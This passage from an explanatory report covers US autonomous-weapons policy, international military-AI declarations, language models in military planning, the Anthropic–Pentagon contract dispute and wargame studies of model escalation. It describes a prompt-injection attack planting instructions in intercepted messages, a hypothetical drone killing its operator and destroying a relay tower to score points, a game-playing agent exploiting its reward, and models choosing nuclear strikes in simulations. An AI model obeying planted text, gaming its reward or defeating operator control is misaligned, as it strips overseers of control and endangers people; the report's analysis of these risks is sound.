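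An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Scharre considers this addition particularly important. If a weapon's software changes every few weeks, how often it is reviewed will depend largely on what counts as a substantial difference.

### Two imaginary weapons on the flow chart

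The directive includes a flow chart of yes-or-no questions for working out whether a weapon needs the senior reviews. Suppose the Navy wants to mount an automatic gun on an uncrewed supply ship. The gun detects and shoots down incoming drones, and a sailor on another ship can stop it.

- *Have senior officials already approved a weapon like this, or is it only semi-autonomous?* No. The gun is new and selects its own targets.
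- *Is it a supervised weapon that protects people on a ship or base from a sudden attack on equipment?* No. There is nobody on the ship.
- *Is it a supervised weapon that defends a crewless vessel against equipment?* Yes.

The gun therefore goes through the ordinary purchasing process without either senior review. Under the 2012 version it would have needed senior approval, because an exempt weapon had to be located with people who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre also notes that the exemption for crewless vessels lacks the words that limit the other defensive exemption to local defence against sudden or massed attacks. It would therefore seem to cover a gun that fires on a crewed patrol boat some way off to defend the supply ship.

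The Army wants a drone that circles over a hundred square kilometres for forty minutes and dives onto any vehicle that its classifier labels as a rocket launcher. The drone is not semi-autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a type of target, and the Pentagon does not count a type as a specific target group. It does not defend anything, and its warhead is lethal. No exemption applies, so the drone needs both reviews. At the first review, officials would want to know how the commander sets the boundaries of the search, what the drone does if jamming makes it lose track of its position, and how the design keeps it from attacking ordinary lorries. At the second review, they would want evidence from tests. If the Army later retrained the drone to hunt fuel trucks, it would probably need both approvals again.

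The Army could avoid the reviews by making the drone send each picture to an operator and wait for permission. The drone would be exempt even if the operator approved every picture within ten seconds. But the Army would have to remove the autonomous mode completely, since a weapon with both modes still needs the reviews. A commander who later modified the drone without senior approval so that it could attack by itself would violate the directive.

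### A procedure without prohibitions

The directive does not ban any autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said so when the Pentagon published the new version and called the update "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. The directive allows even a weapon that searches for individual people and kills them, if officials approve it twice.

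Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic criticised the update at length in 2023. They agreed with Scharre on many points. They welcomed the limit on area and noted, as he did, that the measures now need only provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, rather than "ensure" it. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war.

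Scharre's commentary is mostly about procedure. Under the 2012 version, the purchasing process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the senior reviews. The new version requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and it creates a working group to advise the armed services on doubtful cases. Scharre expects this to help prevent weapons from missing reviews they need.

Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, with no exceptions that officials could approve. It objects that the Pentagon has never explained what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides, and that a waiver can remove the directive's reviews when officials are under the most pressure. The directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in using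 armed drones.

Some of the organisation's complaints are weaker. The new definition of "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, meaning harm to people and things near the target, so the organisation was wrong to worry that it covered only force against the wrong target. The complaint about the word "control" is stronger. The Pentagon deleted several references to control, and an official said one deletion was for technical accuracy. But American diplomats had repeatedly objected to the same word in international talks, so accuracy was probably not the only reason.

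Michael Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the update seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Lawfare, a website on national security law, described it mainly as a clarification. Both can be right, because a programme manager who knows exactly which approvals a weapon needs is more likely to apply for them and to get the weapon built.

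The outcomes of the reviews would show how strict the directive is, but they are not public. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon introduced the senior reviews, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through them. The Congressional Research Service's explanation was that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. Programme managers may also have kept their weapons inside the exemptions. *DefenseScoop's After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews (2023)* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the officials have ever refused one.

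The directive's exclusion of non-weapon systems is a bigger gap than it was in 2012. If the Army puts a classifier in the launcher-hunting drone, three senior officials examine it twice. If the Army runs the same classifier at headquarters and sends the results to an officer who orders missile strikes, the directive requires no senior review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

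### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on February 15 and 16, 2023. The summit's "call to action" urged governments, companies and researchers to prioritize responsible development and use of military AI. It invited states to draw up national strategies and principles, and stressed human oversight and compliance with international law. It did not define an autonomous weapon or rule out any use of AI, and it was not legally binding.

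More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed this modest text, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Israel attended the meeting but did not endorse the text, and the hosts had not invited Russia.

On the second day the United States presented its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. This was more specific and drew heavily on Pentagon policy. States that endorse it undertake to:

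- conduct legal reviews and put senior officials in charge of overseeing high-consequence uses;
- give each system well-defined uses, and test it for those uses throughout its life;
- keep the methods and data open to audit by their own defence staff;
- train users to understand a system's limits and to guard against automation bias;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

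The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision support, so it is broader than Directive 3000.09. For example, it covers a program that ranks targets for an officer, which the directive does not. But it has less force, because a government that ignores it breaks no law and does not have to report to anyone, while an American programme manager who ignores the directive is disobeying an order.

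The United States published a revised text in November 2023 after consulting other governments. The revision left out the February version's commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which critics of military AI would probably have valued most. About 30 states had joined by the time Vice President Kamala Harris announced the new text in London on November 1, and the State Department listed 58 endorsing states a year later. China and Russia were not on the list.

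### The House of Lords inquiry

In Britain, a House of Lords committee examined the government's policy on military AI in *Proceed with Caution*, published on December 1, 2023. The Ministry of Defence had promised an "ambitious, safe and responsible" approach, but the committee found that the ministry's practice had not lived up to this. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control at every stage of such a weapon's life, and lead international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

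The government replied in early 2024. It welcomed the call for caution but declined to adopt an official definition and maintained that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient. It repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that nuclear weapons would remain under human political control.

Without a definition, the statement about fully autonomous weapons is almost impossible to check. For example, British warships carry the Phalanx gun, which would count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but it is unclear whether it is "fully" autonomous.

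The ministry later wrote more detailed internal rules. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a November 2024 Ministry of Defence publication requires "appropriate human oversight", while wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". These phrases leave about as much room for interpretation as the American one.

### Seoul and A Coruña

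South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in September 2024. The summit's "Blueprint for Action" went beyond the call to action by setting out principles on compliance with international law, meaningful human control and accountability, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China did not endorse the blueprint. The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, produced "Pathways to Action", which neither China nor the United States endorsed.

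| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

Governments can add their names after a summit, so the counts vary with the date. Only 35 of the 85 countries present had signed by the end of the A Coruña meeting, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn. RSIS counted 40 later that month. By July, the official list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had grown to 45. It includes Ukraine, which uses drones on a very large scale, and Turkey, where the Kargu-2 comes from. It does not include Israel, Russia, India, Poland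 or the three Baltic states.

The 20 principles do not seem demanding enough to explain the American absence. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. States are to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". The opening paragraph of REAIM (2026) even acknowledges that military AI can improve the protection of civilians and support better-informed decisions. Most of this was already in the Pentagon's directive and in the declaration that the United States had spent 2023 asking others to endorse. The administration had changed since then, and so had the government's attitude to such commitments. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit and argues that any further one would have to do more than produce another document.

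### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy and the rewriting of the directive

On January 9, 2026, four weeks before the A Coruña summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the secondary name the Defense Department has used since September 2025. Under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", it treats speed of adoption as the main measure of success. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so by that account the board could apparently waive the senior reviews it requires. The strategy also calls for AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which soon led to a dispute with the company Anthropic.

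The strategy does not seem to have abolished the human-judgment standard, at least not yet, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) suggested in March that it had. The Pentagon has since referred to the directive as current policy, and in June President Trump ordered an update to it, which would make little sense if the strategy had already replaced it.

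But the Pentagon's own account of the directive is also inaccurate. It told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and its senior reviews exist to approve weapons that can attack without a human operator in the loop.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave Hegseth 90 days to issue a new version of the directive and requires a review every year after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and it must fit a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective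 action. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, which leaves Hegseth free to keep, reword or drop that standard.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also objected to the compressed timetable. The objection is reasonable, since weapons that hit the wrong target may well hit their own side, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

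The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. No new version had been publicly reported by early December, so the January 2023 text appears to remain in force while officials rewrite it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has gone ahead with plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

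### What the voluntary commitments have changed

The clearest effects are on paperwork inside defence ministries. American officials now have to record why a weapon is exempt from review, Britain has written rules on AI for its own staff, and NATO revised its principles on responsible AI in 2024. These changes matter because an engineer who has to write down a system's intended uses and error rates will sometimes discover that nobody knows them. It is hard to say how much of this the declarations caused. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in 2020 and NATO adopted its own in 2021, so the states that endorsed the 2023 texts were often promising to do what they were already doing.

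No government is publicly known to have cancelled a weapon, or refused to use one, because of the REAIM documents or the Political Declaration. This is only weak evidence that the documents had no effect, since armed forces rarely announce such decisions. But the documents give outsiders no way to check whether governments are keeping their commitments, so they put little pressure on a government that would rather not comply.

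Defenders of voluntary declarations argue that they can establish common expectations while treaty talks drag on, and the breadth of support in The Hague gave them some reason for hope. That breadth has not lasted, because China left after the first summit and the United States after the second. Neither faced visible consequences. The declarations now provide a shared vocabulary among mostly European and middle-sized powers, which may be useful if those states negotiate a treaty.

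The directive has had more practical force than the voluntary declarations because people inside the Pentagon have to obey it. But a president can order a new one within 90 days, so some members of Congress want to put its main requirements into law. A bill before the U.S. Senate (2026) would require the Pentagon to review the level of human judgment in autonomous weapons and the AI that supports them, and to ensure that people can switch off systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes related provisions in the two chambers' annual defence bills, whose prospects were uncertain in the summer of 2026. If Congress passed them, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive those requirements, because it can waive only rules that are not in a statute.

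## Language models in planning staffs, from the 2023 trials to the 2026 contract dispute

In 2023 American military staffs began trying out large language models, a new kind of advisory software. Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only gives advice. Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The model can then answer questions, summarise reports and draft plans, which made it attractive to headquarters staffs, who spend much of their time reading and writing documents.

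### The trials of 2023

In April 2023 Palantir released a video of its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to an armed force's maps, sensor feeds and databases. In May Scale AI, a San Francisco company known for labelling training data, released a rival product called Donovan. Users could load intelligence reports and orders into it, ask questions about them, and follow links to the source passages for each answer. Scale said that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was already running Donovan on a classified network.

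In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five language models in its Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of exercises in sharing data between commands. Matthew Strohmeyer, the Air Force colonel in charge, said the staff had given the models secret data, and that one of them had taken ten minutes to answer a request that would normally take people hours or days. Strohmeyer called the test highly successful but did not think the technology was ready for general use. The Pentagon published no error rates, so outsiders could not tell whether the answer was right.

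On August 10 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to find uses for these models across the department and assess their risks. By November the Pentagon had identified more than 180 possible uses. Hicks said most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. The task force closed in December 2024, and a new office took over with money for pilot projects, some in command and control.

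### From a question to a course of action

Palantir's video follows an operator who is watching an imaginary border in eastern Europe:

1. An alert shows enemy equipment gathering near friendly forces. The operator asks what unit it might be, and the model suggests an armoured attack battalion, judging by the equipment.
2. The operator wants better pictures, and the program offers a Reaper surveillance drone. *The operator decides to send it.* The new video shows a tank.
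3. The operator asks for three courses of action to target the equipment. The model proposes an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery, or a ground team with Javelin missiles.
4. The program sends the three options up the chain of command. *A commander decides between them* and picks the ground team.
5. The model works out a route for the team, and the program proposes jamming the enemy's communications. *The operator decides to assign the jammers* and passes on the finished plan.

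People make every decision that moves a drone or a soldier, but the model makes the initial guess about the unit's identity, and the commander sees only the options the model lists.

### Errors that reach the commander

A language model builds its answers from words that are likely to follow, and a likely answer may be false. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers whose brief cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In a military plan, a made-up fact might be the weight a bridge can carry or the number of missiles a team has left. Small error rates also add up. A plan with 20 factual statements, each independently 98% likely to be right, has about a one in three chance of containing a mistake. Donovan links to its sources, which helps if somebody follows the links, but checking takes some of the time the model saved.

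A model's answers also depend on how a question is written. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing a question's layout but not its meaning could shift one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. A change in meaning can affect a plan more. The operator in the video asked for ways "to target" the tanks and got three options for attacking them. Asking how to keep the tanks from crossing the border might have produced a different list.

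An enemy can plant instructions in text that it expects a language model to read. The model receives the user's request and the documents that the program retrieves as one body of text, and it has no dependable way to distinguish the user's instructions from any that appear in the documents. Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in February 2023 that instructions hidden in a web page could redirect a chatbot that read the page. If an enemy expects a headquarters to run intercepted messages through a language model, it could plant an instruction in one of them to leave out vehicles near the northern bridge. An analyst reading the message would find that instruction suspicious, but a model might follow it and omit the vehicles from its summary.

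Missing options are probably the hardest problem to notice, because there is nothing on the page to check. The three options in the video did not include waiting for another drone pass, pulling the friendly troops back, or calling the other side to ask whether this was an exercise. A commander who chooses carefully among three attacks is exercising judgment, but only about how to attack. (Researchers have since used wargames to test whether models' advice leans toward escalation.)

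### The drone that killed its operator

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, Hamilton described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator could forbid an attack. The drone lost points when the operator refused, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. By the beginning of June the story was in newspapers around the world, and some readers thought that a real person had died.

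No one had died, and no simulation had taken place. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run one. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said "We've never run that experiment" and added that they would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Simple arithmetic shows why he thought so. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them:

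| What the drone does | Points at first | Points after trainers add a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and attacks all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower and attacks all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

Training of this kind adjusts a program towards whatever has scored best. If the simulator lets the program shoot at the tower, it may do so by chance during training, score higher, and learn to repeat the attack. It doesn't have to resent the operator or know what an operator is. The designers wanted it to destroy the sites that the operator approved, but they gave points for destroying any site. Giving points only for approved attacks would remove this fault, but designers have to think of such faults first.

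Milder versions have happened. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program drove the boat in circles around a lagoon, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire. It outscored human players without finishing the race.

Language models learn from people's ratings, not from points for destroying missile sites. If raters prefer a complete, confident plan to an admission that the pictures do not show which unit is at the border, training will favour confident plans.

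### The companies change their rules

In 2023 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company deleted that phrase in January 2024 but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors, and Anthropic announced that it would supply its model, Claude, to them through Palantir and Amazon. In December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on defences against drones. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Executives said that democracies needed to lead in AI, and the prospect of large contracts presumably also influenced the companies. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

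Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin describes these terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

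In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

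### What each side wanted

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude's training and testing had not shown it to be reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so following the law would not protect people enough. It also described the limits as part of why its founders started the company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

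The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement carried by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

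Officials had two incidents in mind. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles would not have time for that call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

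The call is the Pentagon's best example. It is a good reason to avoid relying on Claude for air defence, or to buy another model altogether. It is much weaker evidence for the government's later argument that Anthropic might sabotage its own product.

### The government's measures

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 3, he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

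In court, the government interpreted these measures much more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers told the judge that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said the designation before that court would not stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Hegseth's post had implied that both uses were forbidden.

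The government was inconsistent in other ways. On the morning of March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the two laws send challenges to different courts. In California, Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. The order, reproduced on a forum as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, opens by describing the case as part of "an important public debate". In Washington, the court of appeals declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the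 judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", the war with Iran.

Lin decided the California case on August 27. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could use a back door to shut Claude off. According to the evidence, a deployed model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. Government lawyers replied that such models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That may well be true, but it applies equally to every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others.

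The remaining issue was whether the government could trust Anthropic. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and that its threat to use the Defense Production Act made no sense if it really feared sabotage.

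On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had looked at some of the same evidence and given it little weight. One case of refused prompts, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

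Katsas relied on the order of events when he addressed free speech, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. Officials acted against the company only after it refused the clause. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not authorise the exclusion.

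| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, first enacted after a 2010 Senate report on cyberattacks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Struck down the designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Left Claude excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain |

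The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the conflict, because an American company with a security clearance is an unusual adversary. But the 2018 law also refers to people who may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it, and Anthropic had put its limits in a contract for the Pentagon to read, which does not look like sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and argues that Congress had other threats in mind. On retaliation, Katsas's chronology is good evidence that the refusal caused the break, but it explains less convincingly why Hegseth tried to stop every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic at all, when he could have bought another model.

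Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". This worry also has a technical problem. According to Courthouse News, Katsas asked at the hearing in May why Anthropic could not build the ban on autonomous warfare into Claude, and the company's lawyer said this was not currently possible. A model that receives a picture and a request to label the vehicles usually cannot tell whether the label will go to an analyst or straight to a missile. So a contract ban on autonomous warfare would not by itself make Claude stop in the middle of a battle. Other refusals that Anthropic has trained into the model might make it stop, as they did at the disease-control agency, and the Pentagon would have to find those by testing.

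### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

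In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. Without waiting for the judges' decision, the Pentagon was preparing by September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). If Anthropic wins the rehearing, it will be free to compete for Pentagon contracts again, but no court has required the Pentagon to buy from it or accept its terms.

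### Who should set the limits

A supplier knows things about its model that a customer may not, including the conditions in which it fails. A supplier can also decline a sale. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have known whether anyone was breaking its rules. Company policies can also change quickly, as they did at OpenAI and Google. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised these concerns. If only one company insists on a limit, the Pentagon can avoid it by using another company's model.

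The armed forces know far more about operations than AI developers do, can test a model on secret data, and have commanders who answer for its use. But a contract clause allowing "all lawful uses" excludes little in this area. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 allows them after review, and the official who wanted the clause is also rewriting the directive. In practice, the clause leaves many of the limits to Pentagon policy.

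Congress can bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers at once, in public, with rules that the next defence secretary cannot waive. It is slow, and detailed technical requirements could be out of date within a year, which is a reason to keep them out of the statute. Two questions about what the government may do stay the same with each new model: whether a machine may kill without a person approving the attack, and whether agencies may use AI to assemble the movements and contacts of millions of Americans. Elected legislators have a better claim to answer them than Amodei or Hegseth.

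A missile maker states the temperatures at which its missile will work, and nobody calls that a veto over military operations. A developer could similarly state the tasks and conditions for which it has tested its model, and the Pentagon could run its own tests before using it beyond them. Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was largely about reliability, so better test results could in principle remove it. Its objection to surveillance would remain however well Claude performed, because a more capable model would make the surveillance more thorough.

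## Whether AI advisers make escalation more likely

On April 26, 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, MeriTalk reported. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would have stopped the government from spending money on an autonomous weapon system that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects targets for one, without meaningful human control. The bill defined this as human control over the choice of targets and over the time, place and manner of the attack.

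The bill took its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, so, like the directive, it would not have applied to a language model that advised a president to launch nuclear weapons, as long as the president gave the order. Hardly anyone proposes letting software fire nuclear missiles, but planning staffs were about to start testing language models, and researchers began to ask what they would recommend in a crisis.

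### Five models and eight imaginary countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries, each with a short history and goals that sometimes conflicted with its neighbours'. One model ran all eight in each game. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training on human ratings.

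A game lasted 14 turns, each standing for a day. On every turn:

1. The model received the events so far, wrote a short private note on its plans, and chose actions for its country from a list of 27. These ranged from trade talks through cyberattacks to a nuclear strike. It could take up to three actions and send any number of messages.
2. A separate model summarised the consequences.
3. All the countries saw the moves at the same time, and the next day began.

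The researchers ran ten games for each model from each of three starting points (no crisis, an invasion, a cyberattack), or 150 games in all. The prompt said that actions would have real consequences, and the researchers did not tell the models that this was a simulation.

To measure escalation, they sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level *k* a score of 2^*k* − 4. De-escalation therefore scores −2, an ordinary action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. A country's score for the day is the sum over its actions. These are the results for the games that began without a crisis:

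| Model | Average daily score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days from any starting point. GPT-3.5's escalation score rose most steeply, from 10 to 26. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted these jumps. Every model built up its countries' armed forces, even though disarming was an option. GPT-4-Base often used nuclear weapons, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it," while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

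The escalation score can mislead. GPT-4 scored twice as high as Llama 2 Chat, even though GPT-4 took no violent actions and Llama 2 Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. This seems to be because the score is a sum over all actions, so models that do less score lower, and GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions. One nuclear strike also adds only as much to the score as 15 acts of posturing, a weighting few diplomats would accept. The percentages are a better guide to the outcomes people fear.

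### Models and national security experts

Those games had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models simulated teams of experts, with 80 games for each set-up. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second move, they choose a response after the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese crew members.

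Across the two moves there were 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Only some of the differences favoured escalation. All three models recommended holding fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also recommended letting the AI weapon pick targets more often. GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese boats more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

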